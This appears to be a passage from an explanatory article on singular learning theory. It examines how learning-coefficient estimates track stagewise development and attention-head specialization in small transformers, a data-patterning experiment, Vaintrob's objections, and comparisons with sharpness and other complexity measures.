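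An implicit-bias account also predicts the pauses without using λ, because the gradient is small near any point where the loss is flat, and networks trained from small weights learn in stages that produce a similar staircase. But it doesn't predict the sample size at which a Bayesian posterior shifts to a different solution. The architecture explains why polygons appear, because the network has to represent six inputs in two dimensions. Kernel theory explains little about a network with two hidden units, and with a fixed kernel the loss would decay smoothly instead of pausing.

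### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One had about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no feedforward layers, and learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in English text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Each input sequence contained example pairs from a new random linear rule, and the network had to apply that rule to the next input without changing its weights.

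The researchers smoothed the estimates and divided training wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the networks' behavior and internal structure. The language model went through five stages:

| Training steps | What the language model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | predictions from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | use of position, and common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token |
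| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

Other random seeds gave similar divisions. The coefficient here tracked changes that the researchers confirmed with other measures, but they did not use it to predict test error. Its direction would have been a poor guide anyway, because test loss fell in some stages when the estimate rose and also during steps 40,000 to 320,000 of the regression model's training, when the estimate fell. In that same period, the model got worse at regression on inputs much larger than the ones it had trained on. The λ/n law covers only new data from the training distribution, so a falling coefficient does not guarantee good performance on such inputs.

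Many weights in the regression model's normalization layers shrank to zero in this period, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall in the estimate. They say no existing theory of how networks develop accounts for such stages. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall at constant loss, but in its standard examples λ rises as loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues leave open whether changes in the coefficient cause the changes in behavior.

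Estimates made during training also usually fall outside the definition, which applies only at a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues got stable values by pulling the sampler strongly toward the current weights, but a stronger pull means fewer directions contribute to the estimate.

Based on staged learning like that in the matrix example with a rank-2 target, an implicit-bias theorist would expect the model to make simple predictions before complicated ones. This fits the early stages, but not the later fall in complexity. The architecture helps explain what the language model could learn, since its induction heads rely on heads in an earlier layer, but it doesn't explain the timing. A fixed kernel could learn common patterns before rare ones, but it rules out attention heads that change what they respond to.

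When Filan objected that large models' loss curves show no such steps, Murfet answered that a large network learns many things at once, so one part may be changing while the rest is not. He mentioned preliminary results with broadly similar stages in GPT-2 Small, a much larger language model. He was not certain the idea applies to very large models.

### One attention head at a time

If changes are confined to part of a network, the coefficient should be measured on that part. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does this for the attention heads of the same two-layer language model. Its estimator perturbs only one head's weights and freezes the rest. It can also compute the loss on another dataset instead of the training text, to measure how much the head matters for that kind of data.

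The heads' curves started similar and diverged during training, with a distinct pattern for each type of head. Measuring the coefficients on different data gave evidence of how the heads specialized, but it also takes them further from the λ/n law, since the trained weights need not minimize the loss on the new data. As with the stages, these coefficients describe differentiation and do not predict test error.

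The learning coefficients of a model's parts don't always add up to the coefficient of the whole model. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has a coefficient of 1/2 at the origin. If either weight is fixed at zero, the loss is zero whatever the value of the other, so each weight has a coefficient of 0 on its own.

Head specialization can also be explained without learning coefficients. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies heads trained on data with one signal of constant direction and another whose sign flips. With two heads, the similarity between them grows with the strength of the constant signal and falls with the strength of the flipping one. With more heads, some move further from the average direction. This analysis predicts specialization from the data's structure before training, but only for a much simpler dataset than English text.

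### Changing the data to change the coefficient

A harder test is to change the coefficient deliberately and retrain. *Patterning* describes such an experiment with small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network can fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if the network learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to count.

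The researchers used 30 trained networks to look for training examples that would raise the estimated coefficient more for one rule than for the other. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised it for networks that checked nesting but hardly changed it for networks that counted. Among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower coefficient, so adding more of these strings should favor counting. When the researchers retrained 100 networks this way, all of them counted. Average accuracy on the omitted strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

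A second set of strings was meant to raise the estimated learning coefficient of networks that counted. Instead, it lowered the estimates for both kinds of network, and much more for those that checked nesting. The gap between the rules therefore still moved in the intended direction, and average accuracy rose to 0.497, but not by the mechanism the researchers had predicted.

This is the best evidence among these studies that the coefficient can be used to predict what training will find, since it was measured before the retraining. The prediction concerned behavior on unfamiliar strings, because both rules perfectly classify strings like the training data. An implicit-bias explanation is also possible. A network that checks for early nesting errors would misjudge strings whose only fault is at the end, so adding such strings to the training data may have directly favored counting. To separate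 the explanations, researchers would need to add strings that favor counting without changing the estimated coefficients.

A companion experiment on the 3-million-parameter language model changed the training weight of tokens that continue a repeated phrase. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and higher weights made them form earlier. Any of the four accounts would predict that a network does not learn a skill that training does not reward.

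### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that results like these don't confirm the theory's central approximation. The theorems require exact singularities, a fixed model and growing n. Real networks have so many parameters that the approximation's error can be very large at any realistic n, and in the worst case exponential in something like the number of parameters. He concedes that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so he adds two examples.

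One example is a network that learns modular addition with a squared-error loss. A mean-field analysis of this network treats the incoming weights of each hidden unit as a random draw from a common distribution, and experiments reportedly confirm it. In this analysis, each hidden unit adds a fixed amount to the free energy, to leading order. That amount is an integral over the distribution, and no region around a single singularity determines it. It need not be a rational number, whereas learning coefficients always are.

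The other example is approximating a trained weight matrix by a product of two matrices. The singular values of trained weight matrices, which measure the strengths of their modes, often fall roughly as a power of their position in the list, from largest to smallest, with exponents of about 0.3 to 0.5. Using the singular formula requires treating the small values as exactly zero and assuming a clear gap between them and the larger ones. Vaintrob reports that the formula then gets even the growth of the free energy wrong, though he leaves out much of the mathematics.

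Suppose a linear network with 1,000 inputs, hidden units and outputs has to learn a matrix whose i-th mode has strength i^(−0.4), from n training examples with standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1. The strongest mode due to noise has strength of about 2√(1,000/n). The target has 3 modes above that level at n = 10,000, 55 at n = 100,000 and 994 at n = 1,000,000. The apparent rank keeps changing as n grows, and no gap separates the modes above the noise from the rest. Because no mode is exactly zero, the true λ is 500,000 at every n, the same as for a target with no low-rank structure.

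Vaintrob would interpret the estimate as a heat capacity, which measures how fast energy (here, the loss) rises with temperature. Lau and colleagues mention a related 2023 proposal, the "learning capacity", which they describe as a finite-n version of the coefficient.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions about how the estimate changes with the sampler's temperature. If an exact singularity controls the loss at the sampled scale, the estimate should stay about the same. If the curvatures instead fall as 1/i² over very many directions, the estimate grows tenfold for every hundredfold increase in nβ, because ever weaker directions begin to contribute. Vaintrob says that the estimates don't level off in the regimes of interest, although the theory predicts that they should.

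Estimates can be misleading even for a regular model. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* reports values below the theoretical ones for polynomial regression. For a polynomial of degree four, the true λ is 2.5, but with 1,000 inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, noise of variance 1 and a pull of strength 1, an ideal sampler would return about 1.98. The data constrain some combinations of the coefficients so weakly that the pull influences them more than the loss does, which may explain the shortfall. But Furman and Lau recovered known values in deep linear networks, and Lau and colleagues found that the estimates stayed accurate at minima reached by stochastic gradient descent. The estimator can therefore work well when the targets have the exact structure the theory assumes.

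### Whether the leading terms matter at realistic sample sizes

Murfet had answered an earlier form of this objection in his exchange with Skalse. He said that how far the asymptotic formulas apply is an empirical question. The free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly low n in the autoencoder, but it was an open question whether it gives useful insight into larger models with the amounts of data used for language models.

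The autoencoder is a favorable case for that reply. At the switch near n = 600, it had more than 30 examples for each of its 18 parameters, whereas the puzzle about generalization concerns networks with more parameters than examples. The prediction also needed terms beyond the leading two.

In a 2026 online discussion, a critic said that a theory of large n, the number of training examples, studies the opposite of overparameterization, and that the weights that compute a given function generally don't form a small region around one point. A defender replied that calling singular learning theory a theory of infinite data is misleading, because it uses a large-n expansion to describe behavior at finite n, as many successful applications of mathematics do. The defender added that only experiments can establish where the expansion works.

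The critic then said the dispute depends on whether the terms n × loss and λ log n are larger than the terms the theory treats as minor. The critic guessed that networks usually begin to generalize correctly at sample sizes where the "minor" terms still determine which function gets the most posterior weight, and was more confident of this for very wide networks than for mildly overparameterized ones. The critic also thought that calculation could settle some cases without experiments.

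In one of the critic's examples, a Bayesian learner keeps every weight setting whose outputs match the training labels to within a fixed tolerance. If the network can fit the target, a region of weight space with positive volume fits all possible data. The volume of settings that fit doesn't shrink to zero, so λ is 0. The free energy approaches log(1/p), where p is the prior probability of that region. The amount of data the learner needs depends on p, which appears only in the constant term. Chiang and colleagues' random search and Madhow and Wang's theorem concern learners of this kind.

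The critic's guess is right for at least some very wide networks in the lazy regime. In the linearized example with 10,000 features, the "minor" terms cancelled nearly all of λ log n. For ordinary networks that learn features, neither side gave a calculation that settles whether the guess holds. The transformer experiments don't settle it either, because they measure how the estimate changes during training without comparing the sizes of the terms.

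### Comparisons with other measures

A complexity measure can look good in one experiment because almost any measure would have worked there. To avoid this problem, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings in 2019 and checked how accurately more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap. Several measures of sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises around the trained weights, did best, and many based on the size of the weights did badly. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averaging across settings hides the ones where a measure fails. In the settings where each measure did worst, none did better than chance.

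The comparisons by Jiang and colleagues and by Valle-Pérez and Louis came before Lau and colleagues' scalable estimator, so neither included it. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiment resembles the part of Jiang and colleagues' design that varies one setting at a time. It covers only one of Valle-Pérez and Louis's requirements, that a measure follow the error when the optimizer changes. It doesn't test whether the coefficient also follows the error across datasets, sample sizes and architectures.

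Hoogland and colleagues compared the coefficient with statistics of the Hessian for detecting changes during the training of their regression transformer, and only the coefficient gave clear boundaries between stages. For predicting test error, sharpness is probably the harder competitor, because the estimated coefficient can largely follow the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of sharpness, as it did for much of the grokking experiment. A useful comparison would need to include networks for which the two measures disagree.
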